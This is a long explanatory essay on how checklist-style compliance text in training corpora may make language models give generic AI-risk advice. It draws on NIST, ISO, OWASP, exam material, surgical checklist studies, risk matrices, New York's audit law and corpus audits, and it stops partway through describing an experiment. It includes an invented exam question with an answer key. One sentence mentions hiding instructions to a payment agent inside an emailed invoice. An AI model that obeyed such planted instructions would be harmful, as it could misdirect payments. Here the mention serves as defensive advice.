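# How checklist-style compliance text in training corpora shapes model advice on AI risk

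## What compliance text is and how a model might learn from it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, much of it from the public web. That text includes a good deal of writing about how organisations should manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Compliance text is writing meant to show or teach conformity with a rule or standard: exam material, framework documents, checklists and vendor whitepapers (sales documents in the form of technical guidance). People now ask language models questions they would once have asked a risk officer or consultant, including whether a particular AI system is safe to switch on. If models have learned to imitate compliance text, their answers could be laid out like a risk assessment but contain little actual assessment.

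### Framework documents

A framework document is a published scheme for managing risk. The best-known American one for AI is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released for voluntary use in January 2023 and is now revising. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking. Manage covers ranking the risks, assigning resources to them and planning for incidents.

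The four functions are divided into 72 subcategories, nearly all of them sentences describing how things should be. A typical one reads: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." Fifteen of the eighteen subcategories under Map call for something to be documented, usually after another verb ("examined and documented", "identified and documented"). The style is easy to imitate after reading a few pages. Organisations using the framework also rank risks by impact and likelihood, many of them with a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood and severity bands.

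NIST says the actions in its AI Risk Management Framework "do not constitute a checklist". After completing the Map function, an organisation should know enough about the setting to make an initial go/no-go decision. In the Manage function, it revisits that decision and considers alternatives that don't use AI. An adviser who followed this guidance would have to ask many questions about the case. The worry is that a language model might learn the guidance's phrasing without learning to ask those questions.

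ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. It has organisations set up policies and procedures for AI and keep improving them, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023). According to the certification company DQS, an accredited auditor examines the management system in two stages, issues the certificate and returns for periodic checks. Because the audit covers the management system, a company could hold a certificate and still run a badly designed agent.

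The standard costs 225 Swiss francs, so the free web probably contains more summaries of it than copies. ISO's help pages describe one of the standard's core components in terms that would apply equally well to a hospital or a toy shop: "Systematic identification, evaluation, and mitigation of risks related to AI across its lifecycle."

### Checklists

A checklist turns work into boxes to tick. Dunn led the writing of one, the *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (2024), for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP released an update, the *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1*, in May 2024. The checklist is intended for executives and security, privacy and legal teams whose organisations plan to use language models.

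One checklist item is to "Establish the organization's AI RACI chart", a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Another is to "implement least privilege access controls", giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs. A third is to "Incorporate Red Team testing as a standard practice for AI Models and applications", in which a group attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

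Some items are much more specific than these. Dunn tells companies to look again at password resets that rely on voice recognition, because attackers can now clone voices. The problem is that the checklist gives every item equal weight. Its first item, studying how competitors are investing in AI, is not marked as less urgent than least privilege. Dunn argues that checklists reduce oversights, but cautions that this one is not exhaustive and that organisations should go beyond it where their use of AI requires it. Field studies are needed to find out whether checklists help or harm the people who use them.

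### Certification material

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) exam for people who oversee AI in organisations. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), the exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, some based on case studies, and no essays. One sample question asks what an AI impact assessment is mainly for. The options are the return on investment, the potential benefits and harms, the computing power needed and the design components.

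Scenario questions are harder. *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*, a guide from the commercial site Open Exam Prep, tells candidates that three of the four options often look reasonable but only one fits the framework the IAPP expects. If any required approval or document is missing before launch, the guide says, the right action is almost always to "halt deployment, document the gap, escalate per policy, remediate, re-review". The site is not an authority on the exam, but its guide is a fair example of the genre.

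An invented question in the same style:

A retailer is about to launch an AI agent that issues refunds of up to €20. Testing went well. The day before launch, the project manager notices that nobody has signed the impact assessment. What should the head of AI governance do first?

- A. Launch on schedule, check the refunds daily and get the signature within the week.
- B. Ask the engineering lead, who knows the system best, to approve the launch.
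- C. Halt the launch, record the gap and escalate it to the AI governance committee.
- D. Launch on schedule, with an employee approving each refund until the signature arrives.

The answer key lists C as correct because the framework allows no launch before the paperwork is complete. In many shops D would be the better decision, since it keeps the date and risks almost nothing. C is clearly right if the signature is missing because a reviewer found a serious fault, but the question doesn't say why it is missing, and a candidate can get the mark without considering the reason. The answer would also be the same if the limit were €20,000 instead of €20. This is defensible in an exam, which needs one correct option per question and tests whether candidates know the procedure. But it is a poor lesson in giving advice, because the learner earns the mark without weighing the facts.

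In its *Certification FAQs*, the IAPP promises that nothing outside its published outline will appear on the exam, and forbids anyone to circulate the real questions. For many certifications, real questions and answers are still posted online in collections called exam dumps, often by people who sat the exam. Imitation questions are also easy to find, and Open Exam Prep's *200+ Free AIGP Practice Questions* can be used without registration. Researchers have also tested language models on AIGP questions.

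### How frequent phrasing becomes a likely answer

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training procedure then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so the penalty is large when the model makes a confident wrong guess.

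Suppose, with invented figures, that the words "Before deploying an AI system, organisations should" lead on to "conduct a risk assessment" in 70% of cases and to something else in 30%. A model that gives the standard phrase a probability of *q* pays, on average:

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.7, at 0.61. It is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. So training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus.

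A model is less likely to reproduce specific advice than a standard phrase. An engineer who wants to keep an agent away from suppliers' bank details could word the warning in many ways, each of them rare, while the standard phrase has one common wording. A model that always picks the most likely continuation will also write the standard phrase every time, even if it appears in only seven out of ten similar cases in the corpus.

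However, a model bases its predictions on all the preceding text, including what the user has told it. A long, detailed question resembles the parts of the corpus where people argued over details, and a capable model should shift its answer accordingly. The frequency argument is a reason to look for an effect, but it gives no estimate of the effect's size.

Later stages can strengthen or weaken the pattern. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses smaller amounts of selected text. To choose text for both midtraining and pretraining, developers often use a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages so that only the highest-scoring are kept. Orderly, textbook-like compliance text might score well. Developers also upsample some kinds of documents, which means raising their share of the training data. A developer who upsamples exam questions to improve test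 results may also bring in certification material.

These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one by training it further on example conversations, preferences and rewards. This stage could produce formulaic advice even if the corpus did not. If the people who rate answers prefer long lists that look thorough, for example, training will reward long lists. A chatbot's recommendation of a governance committee is therefore not enough to show whether the advice came from the corpus or from post-training.

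### One question, two answers

A wholesaler is about to give an AI agent write access to its payment system, and asks a language model what to do. The agent reads invoices that suppliers send by email and matches them to orders. At present a clerk enters the payments. With write access the agent could create a payment, change a supplier's bank details and release the money, and the bank cannot recall a transfer once it has gone. (The company and both answers are invented.)

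One answer is a list of steps: carry out an AI risk assessment, define roles and responsibilities, apply least-privilege access, keep a human in the loop, log and monitor the agent's actions, train staff and review the controls regularly.

Another example reads, "Let the agent draft payments, but have the clerk release them, and do not let the agent edit bank details. Anyone can email you an invoice, so a fraudster could hide instructions to the agent in one or put in a new account number. When a supplier's account changes, phone them on the number you already have. After three months, look at the agent's errors and consider letting it release small payments to established suppliers."

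The first answer is generic advice, meaning it would read the same for almost any system or organisation, though no item in it is wrong. The second depends on three facts: the agent can move money, strangers can write to it, and the bank cannot undo a transfer.

Compliance text can point to facts like these. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026. OCC (2026) bases the risk rating on the consequences of failure, the power handed over and the degree of human oversight, and gives less weight to how advanced the technology is. It notes that a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A model that had learned from that passage might give the wholesaler better advice. The OCC also discloses that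 it prepared the framework with the help of AI and had a human review it, so earlier models have already partly written some of the compliance text available to future ones.

Generic advice is sometimes the best a model can give. If the wholesaler had given no details, a model could hardly have done more than list the usual precautions or ask for more information. Advice is distorted only when a standard formula displaces facts of the case that should change the recommendation. Changing such a fact can reveal the distortion. For example, a second wholesaler's bank might cap each of the agent's payments at €200, set a low daily total, and send money only to twelve accounts that the company fixed in advance. Letting this agent release payments may be reasonable. If a model gives both companies the same seven precautions, it has missed the difference that should decide its recommendation. If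 it tells both to go ahead once the precautions are in place, it has given the first company bad advice, even if each precaution is sound.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that compliance text distorts models' advice on AI risk has four steps, and each needs a different kind of study.

1. **The text is in the corpus.** Researchers can audit a training corpus by searching it for known documents, or by classifying a sample of pages and counting. An audit establishes what a model could have learned from, and goes no further.
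2. **The model learns its pattern of reasoning.** A high exam score is weak evidence, because of memorisation: answering by recalling a training item instead of working the answer out. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in training data, makes this possible. It is hard to rule out, since the match may be a semantic duplicate, a training item with the same content as a test item in different words. A better test alters the facts of a question until the standard answer is wrong, and then looks at whether the model still picks it.
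3. **The pattern appears in advice.** Here researchers need open questions like the wholesaler's, in pairs that differ by one decisive fact. To trace a fixed answer back to compliance text, they also need models that differ only in their training data.
4. **The advice is worse for it.** Experts can judge answers without knowing which model wrote them, or researchers can follow what happens to people who act on the advice. Either way they need a comparison. A formula may be worse than a good consultant and still better than what the model would have improvised without it.

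The whole claim is less likely to be true than any one of its four steps. If each step had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%.

A single experiment could in principle test all four steps. Researchers would train two models that differ only in their share of compliance text, put both through the same post-training, ask them about pairs of cases like the two wholesalers, and have experts mark the answers blind. No known published study has tested all four steps together, in this way or any other. Cost is one likely reason, since a model has to be fairly capable before its advice is worth marking, and training two such models from scratch is expensive. The available evidence comes from studies of individual steps, often on different models and sometimes on subjects far from AI risk.

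## When checklists improve risk decisions and when they replace them

A model that gives the wholesaler a standard list does harm only if the wholesaler would otherwise have had something better. Surgeons, risk managers and city officials have used standard lists for years, and researchers have studied the results. Their studies are relevant to the fourth step of the claim, that formulaic advice is worse than the alternative. They provide only a point of comparison for that step, because they measured what lists do for people. None of them tested a language model, so they provide no evidence on the first three steps.

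### The surgical checklist

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) list at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the list and 3,955 afterwards, for up to 30 days in hospital. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

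Staff go through the list aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items are plain facts, such as whether the patient has a known allergy or the sponge count is complete. Some apply only to certain patients. If a patient could lose more than half a litre of blood, the team confirms that it has intravenous access and fluids ready. The surgeon also has to tell everyone about critical or unexpected steps in that particular operation, so the answer can't be copied from the previous one.

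The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals in those months could have contributed to the improvement. The hospitals also received much more than the checklist. Each had a local leader and the backing of its management, and the researchers told that leader where the hospital was falling short before the checklist was introduced. Staff then received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The hospitals also had plenty of room to improve. None of the eight had held formal team briefings before, and the share of patients for whom staff took all six of the basic precautions that the researchers tracked rose from only 34% to 57%. At the four sites in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

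Ontario provided a much larger test. In 2010 the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, and nearly all reported using one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. For deaths, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit but not with the halving at the eight pilot hospitals.

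Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial beside the Ontario study that many staff had probably ticked the boxes without doing what the items called for. The hospitals reported their own compliance and had an incentive to report that it was high. A mandate also cannot supply the hands-on help that the pilot sites had. Ontario may also have had less to gain, since its death rate was already less than half the pilot sites' starting rate. The pilot result may have been inflated, as results from uncontrolled studies often are. All four explanations could be partly true.

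Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one American study it covers, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths across all the types of surgery in the study barely changed (0.9% before, 1.0% after). Reviews that pool such studies agree that complications and deaths go down, but *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of those reviews, rated confidence in their results as critically low. The checklist probably helps where staff used to skip important steps and now perform them, but the evidence that merely requiring one helps is weak.

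### Risk matrices

A surgical checklist makes a team state facts about the patient, whereas a risk matrix turns facts into scores and discards the detail. Critics complain that language models recommend risk matrices. Henrico Dolfing (2020), a project consultant and critic of the method, describes the usual procedure as rating each risk for probability and impact, multiplying the two ratings and dealing with the highest scores first.

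*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox, sets out the mathematical problems with risk matrices. Suppose a company divides likelihood into five equal bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), does the same for losses between zero and $100 million, and then has to choose which of two risks to deal with first.

| | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
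| Risk A | 39% (band 2) | $39m (band 2) | $15.2m | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Risk B | 41% (band 3) | $21m (band 2) | $8.6m | 3 × 2 = 6 |

A's expected loss (its likelihood multiplied by its loss) is about 77% higher than B's, but the company would deal with B first. B's likelihood is two percentage points higher, just enough to put it in the next band. A's loss is $18 million higher, but this doesn't raise A's priority because both losses fall in the same band.

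Very different risks can also get the same score. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 19% chance of losing $19 million both score 1, although the expected loss is $10,000 for the first and $3.6 million for the second.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when likelihood and loss are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier risks tend to carry smaller losses. For example, a smaller grid might split likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million, giving two bands each. Among risks whose percentage likelihood and loss in millions of dollars add up to 75, a 37% chance of losing $38 million scores 1 × 1 = 1 and has an expected loss of $14.1 million. A 10% chance of losing $65 million scores 1 × 2 = 2 but has an expected loss of only $6.5 million. Every risk in this group that scores 2 has an expected loss below $12.5 million, and every risk that scores 1 has an expected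 loss at or above that amount. Ranking a 2 above a 1 is therefore always wrong, which is worse than a coin toss that would be right half the time.

That line is contrived, but negative correlation is not rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that many situations mix likely small losses with unlikely large ones. For example, the wholesaler's payment agent may often misread an invoice at little cost, but only rarely send a large sum to a fraudster.

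Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices but accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead "in the hands of the inexperienced, the biased, or individuals with an agenda". Talbot also objects to Cox's examples, saying that the paper's only table of consequences is poor and that the paper groups probabilities into bands without describing them in words. Henrico Dolfing reports that other advocates value the matrix because people can build and use one without training in quantitative methods.

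Better wording would make ratings more consistent, but an expert with perfectly described bands would still give A a 4 and B a 6. A better defence of the matrix is that it can separate extremes. On the five-band grid, a risk in the top corner has an expected loss of at least $64 million, and one in the bottom corner has at most $4 million. That may be enough for a first sort when nobody has reliable numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment with probability distributions, which is probably more than a small wholesaler could manage. But if the wholesaler already has a rough likelihood and a rough loss, multiplying them takes a few seconds and loses less information than using the matrix. Cox's argument cannot show how often real lists of risks contain pairs like A and B.

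### New York's audit law

People can also follow a rule on paper without making the change it was meant to produce, which researchers call symbolic compliance. The best-studied case in AI governance is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, these employers must pay an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and post a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. The *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, gives 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement.

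That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), spending up to half an hour on each site, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

Despite the low numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers an employer only if its tool's output outweighs every other factor, overrules other conclusions or is the sole basis for the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets that test, and two companies could use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

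Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the level under which American employers customarily treat a ratio as a warning sign. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. However, auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish. A person or language model that learned about hiring software from these audits could therefore form too favourable a view of it.

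Enforcement was also superficial. The New York State Comptroller audited it in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department's staff had also not used its formal workbook for assessing possible violations, a checklist of sorts that might have improved their decisions.

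The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner and a larger budget, and the law firm WilmerHale was telling clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement.

### Fairness checklists and vendor forms

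AI companies have also tried checklists. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness work at these companies depended on a few determined people, who risked a reputation for slowing everyone down. One practitioner described being "the annoying squeaky wheel". Many of the practitioners wanted the checklist because an official list would give these people a reason to speak up.

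Several practitioners also worried about box-ticking. One feared that "highly procedural processes" would produce "really procedural understandings of fairness", and another expected teams to game any numerical target. The finished checklist therefore sets no thresholds. Teams using it define their own fairness criteria and consider who might be harmed, and how. Madaio and colleagues took this approach partly from structural engineering, where checklists ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. They also drew a warning from aviation, where researchers found after several airline crashes in the 1980s that pilots had skipped or combined checklist items when they thought other checks covered the same things.

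The study recorded what practitioners wanted and feared, but it did not measure whether teams with the checklist built fairer systems. A follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examined how practitioners adapt such a list to their own work, since a general-purpose one can be too vague to use.

A further problem with forms that vendors fill in for their customers is that the vendor wants the sale. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions for companies that sell AI to governments. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for. But 22 of the 39 FactSheets received the lowest score on training data, and some contained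 phrases that would fit almost any system, such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those referred to a way of measuring performance.

The coalition's own review mainly checked that the forms were complete, so a vendor could pass with answers like these. Officials still found them of some use as a basis for follow-up questions. Completed forms are also compliance text, and many of these are public. Training on them would give a model many examples of answering a risk question without providing the information requested.

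Matt Honea, the security chief of the AI company Hippocratic AI, makes a similar complaint about private buyers in SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*. Honea describes questionnaires with 300 questions, many of which ask vendors to "describe your approach". A careful vendor and a vendor with a good writer can answer these equally well. Some buyers send the same questions to the maker of a marketing chatbot and the maker of a tool that helps doctors make decisions. Honea works for a vendor, so has an interest in shorter forms, and the column offers experience rather than data, but the FactSheet study supports the point about prose answers. Buyers can easily apply one of Honea's tests for a question, which is whether a bad answer would change the decision.

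### Conditions for a useful list

These studies suggest six conditions under which a checklist helps. Nobody has validated these conditions on advice from language models, but an evaluator could use them to assess a model's answer.

1. Someone can check whether each item has been done. "The agent cannot edit bank details" passes, because the wholesaler can try it and see. "Ensure responsible use" does not.
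2. The items cover things that people would otherwise miss. The surgical list seems to have helped most where staff had been skipping basic steps. A wholesaler that already phones suppliers about every new account number gains little from a reminder to do so, while one that was about to switch the agent on without any safeguards could gain a lot even from generic advice.
3. The list changes with the facts. Surgical teams prepare for heavy bleeding only when they expect it might happen. Likewise, a bank's cap on the agent's payments should change the advice to the wholesaler.
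4. A bad answer can change the recommendation. If the agent fails a test with fake invoices, the advice should be to keep it away from payments, and the model should make that clear in advance.
5. Any ranking of risks uses the figures that the user gave. A model that knows the likelihood and the size of a loss should not reduce them to "medium" and "high" before comparing them.
6. The advice specifies who will act, when, and what evidence they will keep. Ontario's hospitals and New York's employers could both report compliance that nobody had checked properly. A model cannot make the wholesaler's clerk phone a supplier, but it can recommend that the clerk do so before releasing any payment to a new account, and that a manager compare the call log with the payments each month.

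## How much compliance text training corpora contain

The first step of the claim, that compliance text is in the training corpus, would probably be the easiest to test if the companies behind the leading models published their corpora, but they do not. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) points out that even developers who release their models for download rarely disclose what they trained them on.

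Researchers therefore study open corpora, most of which come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many commercial developers have also used. An open corpus probably resembles the web portion of a closed one, but researchers cannot use it to learn what else a company added, such as licensed books, purchased standards or training examples written by another model.

### Sorting web pages by topic and format

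In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) introduce WebOrganizer, a tool that labels each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats (the kind of page it is). They drafted the categories from existing web directories, had a large language model sort sample pages into them, and revised any that caused confusion. They then trained two small classifiers, one for topics and one for formats, to reproduce the large model's labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its topic labels 93.5% of the time and its format labels 91.8% of the time.

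Wettig and colleagues ran the classifiers on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, after removing junk and duplicates. These are the categories nearest to compliance text:

| Category | Compliance text it might hold | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | |
| Finance & Business | Regulations, corporate policies | 7.5% |
| Education & Jobs | Training and certification | 5.5% |
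| Crime & Law | Legal commentary | 3.1% |
| *Formats* | | |
| Product Page | Vendors' offers, course descriptions | 11.5% |
| Knowledge Article | Neutral explanations from reputable sources | 3.6% |
| News (Org.) | Blog posts by companies and agencies | 3.4% |
| Truncated | Previews of paywalled documents | 0.9% |
| Legal Notices | Terms of service, privacy policies | 0.6% |
| FAQ | Questions and answers about a rule | 0.4% |

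Compliance text has no category of its own. Finance & Business also covers credit cards and marketing. Legal Notices covers text such as terms of service, which contain little advice on managing risk. A study guide for the AIGP exam could go under Education & Jobs, which includes certification, or under another topic, because the instructions classify educational pages by the subject they teach.

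Combining topic and format gives a narrower estimate. Wettig and colleagues found that the two are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, knowledge articles about finance and business would make up 0.27% of the corpus (7.5% of 3.6%), or about 540 million tokens. Most of that text would be about tax, insurance or management, without mentioning AI.

The corpus is also too old to be much use for measuring text on AI governance. Its pages come from DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing ways to select training data. DCLM's crawls end in 2022, before NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 came out. WebOrganizer's shares therefore reflect plenty of older compliance text, on subjects such as privacy and workplace safety, but almost none about AI.

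Essential-Web is more recent and has finer labels. Hojel and colleagues added twelve crawls from 2023 and 2024 to the older ones and labelled 23.6 billion pages in twelve ways. One label gives the subject as a library-style number with up to three levels of detail. Another gives the page type, with options including "Legal / Regulatory" and "Government / Political". Others rate depth of reasoning and technical correctness. None of these labels specifically identifies compliance text either, and the examples given for "Legal / Regulatory" are contracts and terms of service.

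Still, a researcher could estimate the amount much more closely with Essential-Web, for instance by counting regulatory pages on management or computing that contain little reasoning. Hojel and colleagues used the subject numbers in this way to estimate that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. Their science and engineering training dataset also includes some regulatory pages, because its filter accepts the "Legal / Regulatory" type for engineering and medicine.

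Any count of compliance text in a training corpus would be approximate, because people disagree about how to label web pages. When Hojel and colleagues asked six people to label pages by subject, format, reasoning and reading level, the average agreement between two people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Compliance text would probably be at least as hard to agree on, because a vendor's blog post about the NIST framework, for example, may be part explanation and part advertisement.

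Developers already use these tools to prepare real training data, but not always in enough detail to show how much compliance text it contains. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open family of models, describes a pool of 8 trillion tokens sorted into 480 groups by WebOrganizer's 24 topics and by 20 tiers of quality. Its developers did not sort the pool by format, so a regulator's guidance and a news story about a merger can fall in the same group.

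The frequency argument depends on the share of compliance text among pages that discuss whether and how to deploy AI, not among all pages in the corpus. When a model continues the words "Before deploying an AI system, organisations should", recipes and match reports hardly affect its prediction. Compliance text could be a large share of the pages on deployment even if it is a tiny part of the corpus, because engineers' accounts of particular deployments may be rarer still.

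No known published audit measures how much compliance text training corpora contain, but Infini-gram, which counts exact phrases in open corpora, could help. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) used it to look for leaked test questions. Infini-gram could also count how often "conduct a risk assessment" follows a phrase about deploying AI, and how often more specific advice does. An exact search would miss paraphrases of the stock phrase, so its count would be a lower bound. It would miss even more of the specific advice, which has no standard wording.

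### Exam sites and paywalled standards

Exam questions are easy to collect from the web. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) wrote a program to gather them from itexams.com, examtopics.com and free-braindumps.com for *CyberCertBench*, a test of what language models know about cybersecurity. The pages were public, and the researchers did not have to bypass any technical protection. A crawler gathering training data could have taken the same pages, although Keppler and colleagues did not check whether any corpus contains them.

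The exams cover Cisco and Fortinet networking and security products and a standard for industrial systems, not AI governance, but Keppler and colleagues' description of the sites probably applies to exam dumps in general. Users tend to post questions they found difficult, surprising or likely to come up. Scenario-based questions, free-form answers and practical tasks are underrepresented. These pages would therefore give a model relatively few examples of questions that make a candidate consider a case. The model might also learn some wrong answers, since Keppler and colleagues had to correct or remove questions whose posted solutions were mistaken or inconsistent.

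At least one exam site ended up in an open corpus. Godey and colleagues found that IndiaBIX, an educational website, had published many of the electrical engineering questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, along with answers and explanations. The site's content is in the DCLM data, which the Allen Institute for AI used to train OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

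Crawlers can get some framework documents more easily than others. NIST publishes its documents for free, and researchers have used its standards as source material for CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sell most of theirs. A crawler that visits the sales page for ISO/IEC 42001 gets a description and perhaps a preview, which WebOrganizer would label as Truncated.

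Keppler and colleagues write that frameworks like ISA/IEC 62443, the standard for industrial systems, are rarer in web corpora than general computing knowledge. They did not measure this, but it is plausible and fits the low scores that most models got on questions about that standard. Unauthorised copies may be online, though, and a company could buy a standard and train on it if the licence allowed.

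Many of the free summaries of ISO standards come from people who sell training, software or audits. A summary written to attract customers from every industry is likely to keep the standard's headings and leave out the detail needed to apply it. Free web text about ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore be more generic than the standard itself. NIST's framework also has plenty of summaries, but a crawler can collect the original too.

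### Copied risk sections

People also copy text about AI risk. The clearest evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many of these models come with a model card, which describes what the model does, how its developers trained it and what could go wrong. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) audited the cards as part of their work on *RiskRAG*, a tool that drafts risk reports.

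They downloaded a July 2024 snapshot of the site and searched each card for sections with headings such as risks, limitations, bias or misuse.

| | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 765,973 | |
| Models with a card | 461,181 | 60% |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 | 14% |
| Different risk-related texts | 2,672 | 4% |

The remaining 96% of the risk-related sections repeated one of those 2,672 texts exactly. On average, each text appeared on 24 cards. Exact matching understates the repetition, because a section with a single changed word counts as a different text, and Rao and colleagues saw many sections that people had only slightly modified.

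Some copying is reasonable, because many developers take an existing model, train it a little further and publish the result, and most of the original model's limitations still apply. But the new training may add risks. A developer who adapts a general chatbot to give advice about medicines and keeps the old risk section has left out the most important risk. Rao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers complained that risk sections were vague and lacked detail. Each of these documents describes one model and is written by someone who had just built or modified it, so they should be among the easiest places to find specific statements about AI risk.

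Deduplication, the removal of repeated pages from a corpus, might not remove repeated risk sections. Hojel and colleagues removed exact copies of whole pages, which made up 63% of the 248 billion pages they started with. They then compared pages within each crawl and removed those that shared roughly 70% of their text. Two model cards with identical risk sections but different names, settings and test results could both remain in the corpus. Rao and colleagues did not look at training corpora, so it is unknown how many copies of each section a model is trained on.

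### Pages written by chatbots

The OCC disclosed that AI helped to prepare its framework, but other publishers reveal their use of AI only by accident. Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, publishes a *Data Privacy Credentials Guide* that compares certifications for privacy and security professionals. Just before its AIGP section, the guide contains a chatbot's reply to whoever was editing the page. The reply begins "Great catch — you're absolutely right" and offers a "WordPress-ready section" to paste in.

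The pasted section lists the exam's four domains, describes who should take it and recommends further certifications. Its practical advice includes "establish thresholds and guardrails" and "schedule bias/robustness/security tests", without specifying which thresholds or tests a given system needs.

This is a single page, and the reply is visible only because nobody deleted it. A careful editor would have removed it, so counting such slips would greatly underestimate the amount of machine-written text. Still, the example shows how a model's phrasing can return to the web under a company's name. If a later model trains on the page, it learns from an earlier model's summary of the exam as well as any that people wrote.

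### How quality filters concentrate exam questions

Developers discard most of a web crawl, often using a quality classifier, and this filtering can considerably change the share of compliance text. Godey and colleagues tested how such filtering affects exam-like pages while building Gaperon, a family of open French and English models.

Godey and colleagues had noticed that 24% of MMLU's questions appeared word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, compared with 1% for its predecessor, OLMo 1. Both figures are rough, since the search missed reformatted questions and also matched uninformative ones such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The two models' developers had filtered their data with different classifiers, so the researchers wanted to know whether the choice of classifier could explain the increase.

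The experiment went as follows:

1. They chose 35 items from three tests: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and 10 from GPQA, which consists of very difficult science questions. The MMLU items covered anatomy, computer security, geography, physics and moral scenarios.
2. They turned each item into a separate document with the question, any answer choices and the solution.
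3. They mixed these documents with 99,965 ordinary pages from FineWeb, an open web corpus, for a total of 100,000.
4. They had four quality classifiers score every document, and noted where the 35 items ranked.

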